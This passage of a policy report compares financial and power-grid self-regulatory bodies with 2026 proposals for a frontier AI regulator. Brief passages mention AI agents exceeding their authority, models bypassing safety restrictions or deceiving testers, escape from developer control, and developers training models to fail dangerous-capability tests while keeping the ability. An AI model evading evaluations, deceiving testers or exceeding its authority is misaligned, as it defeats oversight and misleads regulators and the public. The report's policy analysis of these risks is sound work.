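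This was very fast, but the rules were modest. They covered only the companies in the S&P 500 index and ran as a six-month pilot, so a mistake would have been easy to correct. The exchanges also had good reason to agree on a common rule, since any exchange that paused trading on its own would have lost business to its rivals. The head of the agency brought them together, so the episode is as much evidence for an active supervisor as for self-regulation.

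A fuller solution took longer. In September 2010 the SEC extended the pilot to the thousand or so companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds. On May 31, 2012, 756 days after the crash, it approved the replacement, also initially as a pilot, which prevents trades outside a set price band.

### The audit trail that took 14 years

The crash also showed how little of the market regulators could see. Each market kept its own records, and SEC staff could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence, as Simon (2019) told a Senate committee. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed that the exchanges and FINRA build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order for listed stocks and options until it was executed or canceled. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, and the SROs reported full implementation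 on July 15, 2024.

The SEC was responsible for some of the delay. According to the dates in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the SEC took 26 months to turn its proposal into a rule and another 21 months to approve the SROs' revised plan. The SROs spent about 31 months writing that plan, and building the system took almost eight years.

Construction of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) went badly from the start. In January 2017, a majority of the SROs chose Thesys Technologies from ten bidders. The SROs had to begin reporting their own data by November 15, 2017. They asked for more time, but SEC chairman Jay Clayton, who now leads Trump's AI task force, refused. They missed that deadline and then new ones they had set themselves, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Set New CAT Schedule After Missing Deadline* (2018). They began reporting a year late.

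In February 2019 the SROs replaced Thesys with FINRA, which had not taken part in the vote, according to an announcement by their joint venture, the CAT NMS Plan. Simon, who chaired the venture's operating committee, said that Thesys could not fix its shortcomings in time or at a reasonable cost. He expected the system to be complete by July 2022, but it took two years longer. FERC's 90-day deadline for substation security had worked because NERC only had to write a standard. A deadline is much less useful when the SRO has to build something difficult and the supervisor has nobody else ready to do it.

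The committee's structure made it hard to control costs. Each SRO has one vote, but a few companies own several exchanges each. FINRA complained that four of these companies held 21 of the 27 votes, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Brokers, who must report their orders and help pay for the system, are represented only by an advisory committee, which has no vote. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the law lets only SROs vote on committees of this kind.

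In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build. By the end of 2022 the SROs had spent $518 million, and it was still incomplete. The annual budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, more than four times the SEC's original estimate of $55.8 million. Bad management was probably not the only reason, since the plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year and the system handled 154 trillion events in 2024.

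The dispute over who should pay for the audit trail ended up in court. A funding order that the SEC approved in 2023 divided the costs equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the SRO involved in a trade. But it let the SROs pass their share on to their members, so brokers could end up paying everything. In *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the order on July 25, 2025. It found that the SEC had not justified changing its earlier position that both SROs and brokers must pay, and that the SEC had relied on its 2016 economic analysis after the real costs had turned out to be several times higher. The court did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful.

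In March 2026, the SEC approved another funding model, which no longer lets the SROs charge their members a separate fee to recover their own share. Market participants have challenged that model too, and it expires in March 2028. On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take control of the database and to pay its own costs with money from Congress. The SEC had concluded that governance by 29 SROs made the system difficult to administer, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that a change was unlikely before late 2027.

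The audit trail works. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC has used it to prosecute an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which someone trades ahead of other people's orders. But the SEC now wants to run the system itself, which is fairly strong evidence against giving a large technical project to a committee of competitors. It is weaker evidence against SROs in general, because the SEC chose the committee structure and a single SRO might have done better.

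### Listing a product overnight

Futures exchanges, which also regulate their own members, can act within days when they want to sell a new product. Since 2000, Congress has let an exchange list a contract by certifying to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that the contract complies with the law, a procedure called self-certification. Under the CFTC's regulation 40.2, trading can begin on the next business day. The CFTC does not have to approve the contract, but it can object beforehand or intervene later.

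On December 1, 2017, two Chicago exchanges, CME and Cboe, certified futures contracts on bitcoin. Cboe's contract began trading nine days later and CME's the following week. The exchanges had discussed their plans with CFTC staff beforehand. But FIA, the brokers' trade group, objected in an open letter that the exchanges had not held a proper public discussion of the risks, including how large a deposit traders should have to put down. The risks mattered to brokers because a broker has to cover the loss if a trader cannot pay, and if the broker fails too, other brokers may have to contribute through a shared guarantee fund.

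Bitcoin lost more than half its value within two months, but none of the clearinghouses, which guarantee the trades, failed. The exchanges' precautions therefore seem to have been adequate. FIA still had a point, because the exchanges stood to earn the fees while the brokers carried much of the risk.

Event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, have caused more trouble. The CFTC can prohibit contracts on subjects such as war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Crypto.com and Kalshi used self-certification to list contracts on sports results. Customers could buy them even in states that restricted sports betting. Nevada ordered Kalshi to stop in March 2025, and later that year federal judges in New Jersey and Maryland disagreed about whether states could interfere.

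The CFTC first asked for public comment on possible new rules in March 2026, more than 400 days after the first sports contracts appeared. By then the exchanges had a large business to defend, which makes a prohibition harder to impose than it would have been at the start.

Self-certification is fast because a product can launch before restrictions on it are worked out. That may be acceptable for a futures contract on a new type of grain, since a regulator can stop the trading if something goes wrong. It would be riskier for an AI model whose developer had published its weights, the numbers that make the model work, because nobody could recall the copies.

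### Old rules for generative AI

FINRA has dealt with generative AI mainly by applying its existing rules. *Regulatory Notice 24-09*, published on June 27, 2024, nearly 19 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, reminded brokers that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology they use. It created no new requirements. If a firm uses a language model to help supervise its staff, for instance, its procedures should cover the model's accuracy and reliability. The rules on communications with the public apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

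FINRA addressed AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited human direction, in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It warned that an agent might exceed its authority or take a series of steps that is hard to trace afterwards. It suggested, but did not require, that firms consider restricting agents' access to systems, keeping records of their actions and deciding where a human should check their work.

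General rules have the advantage that they applied to chatbots and agents from the first day a broker used them, but a firm has to guess what adequate supervision of an agent means until FINRA gives more detailed guidance or brings a case. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a more specific rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025 after strong industry objections.

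FINRA could rely on old rules because it and its predecessor had spent decades writing them. A new SRO for frontier AI would start with no rules, and would have to write broad duties before it could apply them to new developments.

### Comparing the response times

The table adds the power grid cases to those from finance. Some intervals end in a filing, a product or guidance because no binding rule followed in that period.

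| Episode | Interval | Days | Who moved first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses | Flash crash to SEC approval | 35 | SEC chairman | No |
| Price bands | Flash crash to SEC approval | 756 | Exchanges and FINRA | No |
| Audit trail rule | Flash crash to SEC rule | 804 | SEC | No |
| Audit trail database | SEC rule to full operation | 4,380 | SEC | Yes, missed |
| Bitcoin futures | Certification to first trading | 9 | Exchanges | No |
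| Sports contracts | First listing to CFTC request for comment | More than 400 | Exchanges | No |
| Generative AI at brokers | ChatGPT's release to FINRA guidance | 575 | FINRA | No |
| Substation security | Metcalf attack to FERC approval | 583 | FERC | Yes, met |
| Cold weather | 2011 freeze to FERC approval | About 3,850 | NERC | None for the first standard |
| Data centers | FERC order to NERC proposal | About 120 | NERC, with voluntary work | Yes, met |

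These figures do not show that SROs are faster than agencies. After the flash crash, the SROs' trading pauses took 35 days and the SEC's audit trail rule took 804, but a short trading pause is far simpler than a national database. Agencies can also act quickly in an emergency. In September 2008, within a week of the bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers, the SEC banned short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in the shares of about 800 financial companies. The SEC's chairman later said that, on balance, the agency would not do it again, so acting quickly may have led to a worse decision.

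The sample is also small and unrepresentative. It consists mostly of well-known episodes, which people remember because something went wrong or because the response was unusually fast or slow. Neither the Metcalf attack nor the freeze involved new technology. If an SRO fixes a problem before it causes damage, there is no crisis to start counting from, and the choice of starting point can change a measured response time by years. A fair test would compare similar problems chosen in advance, some under SROs and some under agencies, including those for which nobody ever wrote a rule.

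Within these limits, the speed of the response seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the kind of regulator. SROs moved quickly when the change was small or when their members stood to gain from it. Pressure from the supervisor helped with the trading pauses and substation security, but it did not prevent the audit trail's delays.

Even the fastest of these rules would have been slow for frontier AI. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*), and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, on September 22 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). A rule written in response to Fable 5.1 as quickly as the trading pauses followed the flash crash would have arrived two weeks after Opus 5.5.

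An SRO could not write a new rule for each model at that pace. It would need standing rules that apply to any model above a threshold, including models not yet built. The trading pauses worked this way. Once the SEC had approved them, a sharp price movement halted trading without another vote. But a dangerous capability in an AI model is much harder to measure than a 10 percent change in a share price.

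## The 2026 proposals for a supervised frontier AI body

Four plans for a supervised SRO to oversee frontier AI appeared between April and July 2026. They came from Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School student; Google; Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; and a group in the Trump administration that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By early December, Congress had not enacted any of them, and the administration's plan had stalled.

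### A summer of improvised restrictions

The idea gained support because the government had begun to hold back models without an agreed procedure. In June, export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the order blocked access to the models overnight, and Anthropic then negotiated their release for two and a half weeks without rules or precedent. Hoping to avoid a similar order, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI released it to the public in July, after testing with the Commerce Department.

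*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls this "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule. Developers have a practical reason to agree, because they can't schedule a release around a negotiation whose rules they don't know.

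CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests models, was in no position to take over. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An SRO could pay better than CAISI, but it would also struggle to find people who understand frontier models and have never worked for a company that builds them.

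Trump's advisers also disagreed about how much to regulate. In May he scrapped an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had talked him out of it in a last-minute call, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Bessent, who feared AI-led cyberattacks on banks, and chief of staff Susie Wiles later persuaded Trump to sign a scaled-back version. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Supporters of regulation probably couldn't hope for more from Trump than a private body that began with voluntary tests, and Kahn thinks this made Hassabis's version politically astute.

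### Google's FARO

Thomas published his article on the website Lawfare on April 29. He wants Congress to create a new supervising agency and turn the Frontier Model Forum into an SRO that every large developer must join. Google announced its white paper, which links to his article, on June 25 in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Google calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, and suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it.

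The FARO would begin by reviewing documents. Each frontier developer would publish a safety framework containing its risk thresholds, its measures to protect unreleased models from theft and its plans for serious incidents. The developer would hire an outside auditor to check once a year whether it had followed the framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Once the FARO had settled on technical standards, auditors might examine the models themselves.

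This kind of audit compares a company with its own promises, so a developer with a lax framework could pass every year. The old peer reviews of accounting firms, which Arthur Andersen passed, had a similar weakness. Google's proposal would also give auditors predefined sets of documents, such as model cards (developers' technical summaries of their models). Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor completed the report, and only the FARO would see the final version. A chance to respond is fair, and some secrecy is sensible when a report describes security weaknesses. The restriction on documents is harder to defend, because the examiners of Madoff's and Peregrine's firms missed the frauds by trusting what those firms had given them.

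It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google describes the precedents it cites as bodies with binding rules, and would make any company that has developed a frontier model a member. But Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary". The precedents don't settle the question either, since they include the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join, as well as FINRA and NERC.

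Google would at first define frontier models by the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though it considers a count of operations both too broad and too narrow a measure of risk. The FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, would then replace the count with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

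### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his own plan on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It emphasizes direct testing of models more than Google's plan does. Developers would voluntarily share a model with the new body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and check whether AI agents try to bypass their safety restrictions or show signs of deception. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

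Hassabis's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, although Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days. A developer could therefore comply by handing over a model two days before release, which would leave testers too little time to find subtle problems.

The body would update its tests roughly every quarter at first and drop those that had become too easy. It would initially develop the tests in consultation with the developers, and later build held-out tests that it kept secret from them. Hassabis wants the held-out tests to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well on a test without having the general ability the test is supposed to measure. On tests for dangerous abilities, a developer would instead be tempted to train its model to fail or refuse the questions it expected, while leaving the underlying ability in place. During the voluntary stage, the developers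 would know a good deal about the tests, so good results would be weaker evidence of safety than they appeared.

Quarterly updates would also be difficult under FINRA's procedures. If each new test counted as a rule that needed approval, the SEC's ordinary 45-day review would take up half the quarter. Thomas would avoid this by letting updated tests take effect immediately and giving the supervisor time to suspend them afterwards.

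Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks that the body sets. Those scores track danger better than a count of computing operations does, but somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules could skip the benchmarks or report only its weaker scores. Hassabis expects developers to want the frontier label, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset". That may be true for a startup looking for investors, but it seems less likely once the label brings a test that can block a product.

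Most ambitiously, he suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not explain who would decide whether it was necessary. Without protection from Congress, rivals that agreed to slow down would risk an antitrust suit, so the body could hardly use this power during the voluntary stage. Developers outside the United States also might not slow down.

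Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have seats. He hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026.

### The Treasury plan

Bloomberg reported the administration's plan in the same week. The regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would both have a larger role in setting safety standards, according to the version of the story in Claims Journal. This differs from the other plans. Banks buy AI systems and are obvious targets for AI-assisted attacks, so they have reasons to want strict tests beyond any that developers have. Investors had no comparable voice on the NASD committees that protected Nasdaq's dealers.

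The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor. The statute that FINRA operates under covers associations of brokers and dealers, so the SEC would need new authority from Congress to bind AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held in July, although each was considering going public. The CFTC and FERC also have explicit statutory authority over SROs, although Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency that does. Bessent's concern about the banks may therefore explain the choice better than the SEC's authority does.

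### The alternatives from Anthropic and OpenAI

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each praised or accepted outside testing but proposed different institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI used the International Atomic Energy Agency as his example and proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

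Anthropic set out its position in a framework in June, then turned it into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes both. The framework would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Under the bill, these companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review the companies and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

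The bill grants a much weaker power to block models than Amodei had called for. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had just lost two models to export controls overnight, so it had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, but a dangerous model could be released before the court hearing ended.

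According to Baker Botts, no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on this scale. The threshold concerns what a model might do, however, so the lack of such incidents does not show that it is too high. Critics still doubted that the government would ever meet the threshold, and they objected that companies would pay their own evaluators. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

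The table compares the four SRO plans with Anthropic's framework and draft bill. Much about the Treasury plan remains unknown.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Treasury plan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | New federal agency | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal government, agency not named | SEC | No SRO; Commerce regulates directly |
| Members or companies covered | Developers above thresholds set by law | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Developers whose models meet the body's benchmarks | Developers of state-of-the-art models | Largest developers, by model size and by AI revenue or research spending |
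| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Industry, according to later reports | Developers pay their evaluators |
| Board | One seat per member, plus independent directors | Independent directors and industry | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not disclosed | None |
| Tests | Set by the SRO, for catastrophic risks | Audits of procedures first, technical standards later | Cyber, biological and deception risks | Not disclosed | By developers and outside evaluators |
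| Power to block release | SRO can block or suspend a model | None specified; developers attest before release | None at first; later, models must pass | Not disclosed | Commerce must ask a federal judge |
| Open and foreign models | No separate rule | Other governments would accept the FARO's checks; no separate rule for open models | Same rules for all | Not disclosed | Not reported |

### What FINRA does not do

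Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* notes that FINRA rarely vets investment products before they reach the market. It supervises the firms that sell them. A body that tested every frontier model before release would work more like the FDA, so FINRA is a better guide to who should fund an AI regulator and sit on its board than to how the regulator should test models. The National Futures Association is a closer precedent because it approves the mathematical models that swap dealers use to calculate collateral. However, it can check those calculations against market prices, and nothing equivalent exists for testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist.

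Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because it rests on nearly a century of securities law and an experienced agency. They quote Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and finds "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it. The lack of a general AI law is a serious problem for Hassabis's voluntary stage, because the body he proposes would have nothing to enforce. It is a smaller problem for Thomas, who wants a statute first. Congress gave NERC its powers in a single section of an existing law, although NERC already had decades of voluntary standards to build on.

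The Cato Institute warns of the opposite danger in copying FINRA, that close government supervision would cause the delays an SRO is supposed to avoid. A 30-day limit on the review would partly answer this objection, but it would not cover an appeal after a failed test, which could take much longer.

The voluntary start is harder to justify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's publication, Fortune, that he understood the pragmatic case for it, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis does not give a date for making the tests mandatory or say who would judge whether they had become reliable enough. A new test may well be wrong, so it makes sense to try it out before using it to block products. But the power industry kept its voluntary rules until a blackout hit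 50 million people, and a developer with poor results could always argue that the tests needed more work.

Another worry is that a few large firms would write rules for everyone else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, and Axios expects startups and open-source developers to find it much harder. Even Bessent told a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which protects most small companies. The exemption would help a startup less when it is about to cross the threshold, because its future competitors would have helped develop the tests it must pass and would have years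 of practice with them.

Some critics reject any industry involvement in the rules. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards. They also called for mandatory, independent audits. Deciding which risks are unacceptable is partly political, and engineers have no special authority to do it. They have more to contribute on how to measure risks, so a statute could let the government choose the harms and the SRO design the tests. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas whose paper on the constitutional objection appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), doubts that existing government systems can detect the dangers or judge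 the developers' safeguards. If he is right, the government would need considerable outside help to write the standards ARI wants.

All the plans are probably weakest on foreign and open models. Hassabis would apply the same rules to every frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. But he told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open models beyond any government's control. A ban on deployment could keep American companies from offering such a model to their customers, but it would not stop somebody from downloading the weights from a foreign server. Kahn also notes that a country could build a dangerous model for its own military and never seek access to the American market. International agreements might help with both problems, and Google and Hassabis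 each hope that an American body would lead to them.

In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that early design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style regulator was viable and effective. The objections above support this view, since most apply only to some versions of the model. For example, Hassabis's and Thomas's plans differ on whether a statute comes first, which determines whether anyone can enforce the rules. The administration never published its design choices, so outsiders could not tell which objections would have applied to its plan.

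### How the White House plan stalled

Hassabis's essay drew unusual praise from his competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Sacks thought the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. This agreement ended soon after officials started turning the idea into policy.

In mid-August, officials presented their plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. During the week of August 17, Trump called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said he opposed the plan. Mint, citing Politico, reports that another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but urged him to appoint people who, like Zuckerberg, preferred light regulation. The two accounts are compatible, and a regulator run by such people might have suited Meta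 nearly as well as no regulator.

In an essay that month, Zuckerberg had argued that any policy that delayed a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. Hassabis's review conflicted directly with this position because it could take up to 30 days, though the actual delay might be shorter if a developer submitted a model while finishing its own tests. The argument about competition with China also had more force than usual that summer. In July the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive American systems, and Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over government approval of models.

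Sacks offered a looser alternative based on the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which draws partly on Politico. Cooperation would be voluntary, an approach Musk and others supported. Audiences can learn what a film contains from its rating, and a bad rating can cost the studio money. A similar label might influence a company choosing an AI supplier, but it would not stop a criminal from using a dangerous model.

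Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that by mid-September Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken to Trump about their concerns and stalled the plan. Officials had also circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if Trump had signed the order, it probably could not have forced developers to join or given the SRO power to fine them, because FINRA and NERC get such powers from statutes.

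All three executives had business reasons to resist the plan. Meta and Musk's xAI would have had to submit their models, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that want to train new models quickly. Supporters had interests too, since Google and its competitors would have helped run the regulator. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the plan was good. But a few phone calls to the president were enough to stop it, and a regulator that depended only on his support would have been just as vulnerable to such calls.

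On September 25 Trump announced that Bessent would not become his AI czar, saying he wanted to keep him at the Treasury, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*. Jay Clayton got the job in October. Hassabis's hope of a working body by the end of the year was by then unrealistic, because Clayton's recommendations are not due until February 2027.

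### Congress turns to direct regulation

While the White House hesitated, members of Congress proposed bills that would mostly give power to government departments. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could restrict the model's development, internal use and release. Under Anthropic's draft, the secretary would have to go to a judge first.

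In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that would rely on the federal government for testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026).

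Other proposals go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Google's starting threshold. The Senate and House versions both went to committees. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a system of federal charters, modeled on the licensing of national banks, under which Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has not yet introduced it as a bill.

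The November elections made direct regulation more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is now revising the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

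Democrats still can't pass such a law alone. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. In late November, Tam's *United States* described several bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules, none of which had become law. The states have moved faster. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

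This deadlock resembles the one that Thomas described in April. He argued that opponents of heavy regulation could not override state laws without the votes of safety advocates, who could not get binding federal rules if the industry blocked every bill. An SRO would give safety advocates enforceable rules and give the industry uniform standards that it helped write. That bargain looks harder now. ARI and its allies oppose both of the industry's gains, because they want the government to write the standards and the states to keep the right to go further. They also have less reason to compromise after the election. But Trump can veto direct regulation until January 2029. If Clayton recommends an SRO in February, some Democrats may prefer one with a strong supervisor to two more years without a federal law. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made plans for their own standards body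 without a government supervisor.

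## The AI companies' own standards body without a supervisor

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

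The companies had wanted federal oversight. After the White House plan stalled, officials told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story. SAFA could therefore later become a supervised SRO, as NERC did, but FERC certified NERC 38 years after it was founded.

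By early December, none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch. Most of what is known about SAFA comes from The Information's unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her publication had not independently verified the story. OpenAI has confirmed the talks but not the details, so the design may well change.

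### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also work out what the companies' existing safety promises require in practice. For example, if a developer promises to test its models thoroughly, nobody can check whether it has kept the promise until somebody specifies the tests. Common rules on reporting incidents would let outsiders compare developers, which is hard if one company reports every near miss and another reports only actual damage.

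The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but according to 李, some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want to add more tests to its program. They have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA leaves testing to others, it will depend on auditors for evidence, and the developers that set up SAFA will have helped decide who qualifies as an auditor.

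Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group expects Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The three founders would thus have a large say in whether their competitors' models face the same evaluation as their own. Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers.

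The candidates to lead SAFA include former Trump AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, former Biden science adviser Arati Prabhakar, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group has considered Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organization METR, as a scientific adviser. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but not everyone on the group's list.

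A respected leader would help only if the founding companies could not easily dismiss him or cut his budget. Charles Bowsher had run the government's audit agency before he chaired the accountants' Public Oversight Board, but his reputation gave the board no power over the accounting firms.

SAFA lacks most of the features of a supervised SRO, and the companies have yet to disclose several others:

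| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Federal statute | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Undecided, but no law requires it |
| Funding | Fees from members | Not disclosed |
| Board | Public and industry governors | Not disclosed |
| Supervisor | SEC | None |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not disclosed, but no agency would hear them |

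SAFA could still bind its members by contract. A developer might agree to follow the standards, admit evaluators and accept an arbitrator's decision if it broke the rules, and a court could enforce that agreement. But a member that found the rules too expensive could leave when the contract allowed. Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators at Anthropic in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei compares them to the officials who monitor banks, but Karpf points out that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

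### A company that refuses to join

Meta is the obvious test, because Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. SAFA could tell the public that it had not assessed Meta's models. If large customers or insurers then insisted on an assessment, Meta would have a commercial reason to cooperate, much as nuclear operators need good evaluations to keep their insurance affordable. This pressure could work for models sold to banks but would do little about models that anyone can download for free.

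SAFA's members would risk antitrust suits if they went further and refused to do business with outsiders. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas firms that did not belong to it. It gave the firms no explanation or hearing, and the Supreme Court held that the firms could sue under antitrust law. Google, which rents computing power to other AI companies, would run a similar risk if it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to deny that computing power to any developer outside SAFA. Brokers in the 1940s could legally give outsiders worse terms because Congress had authorized it in the Maloney Act.

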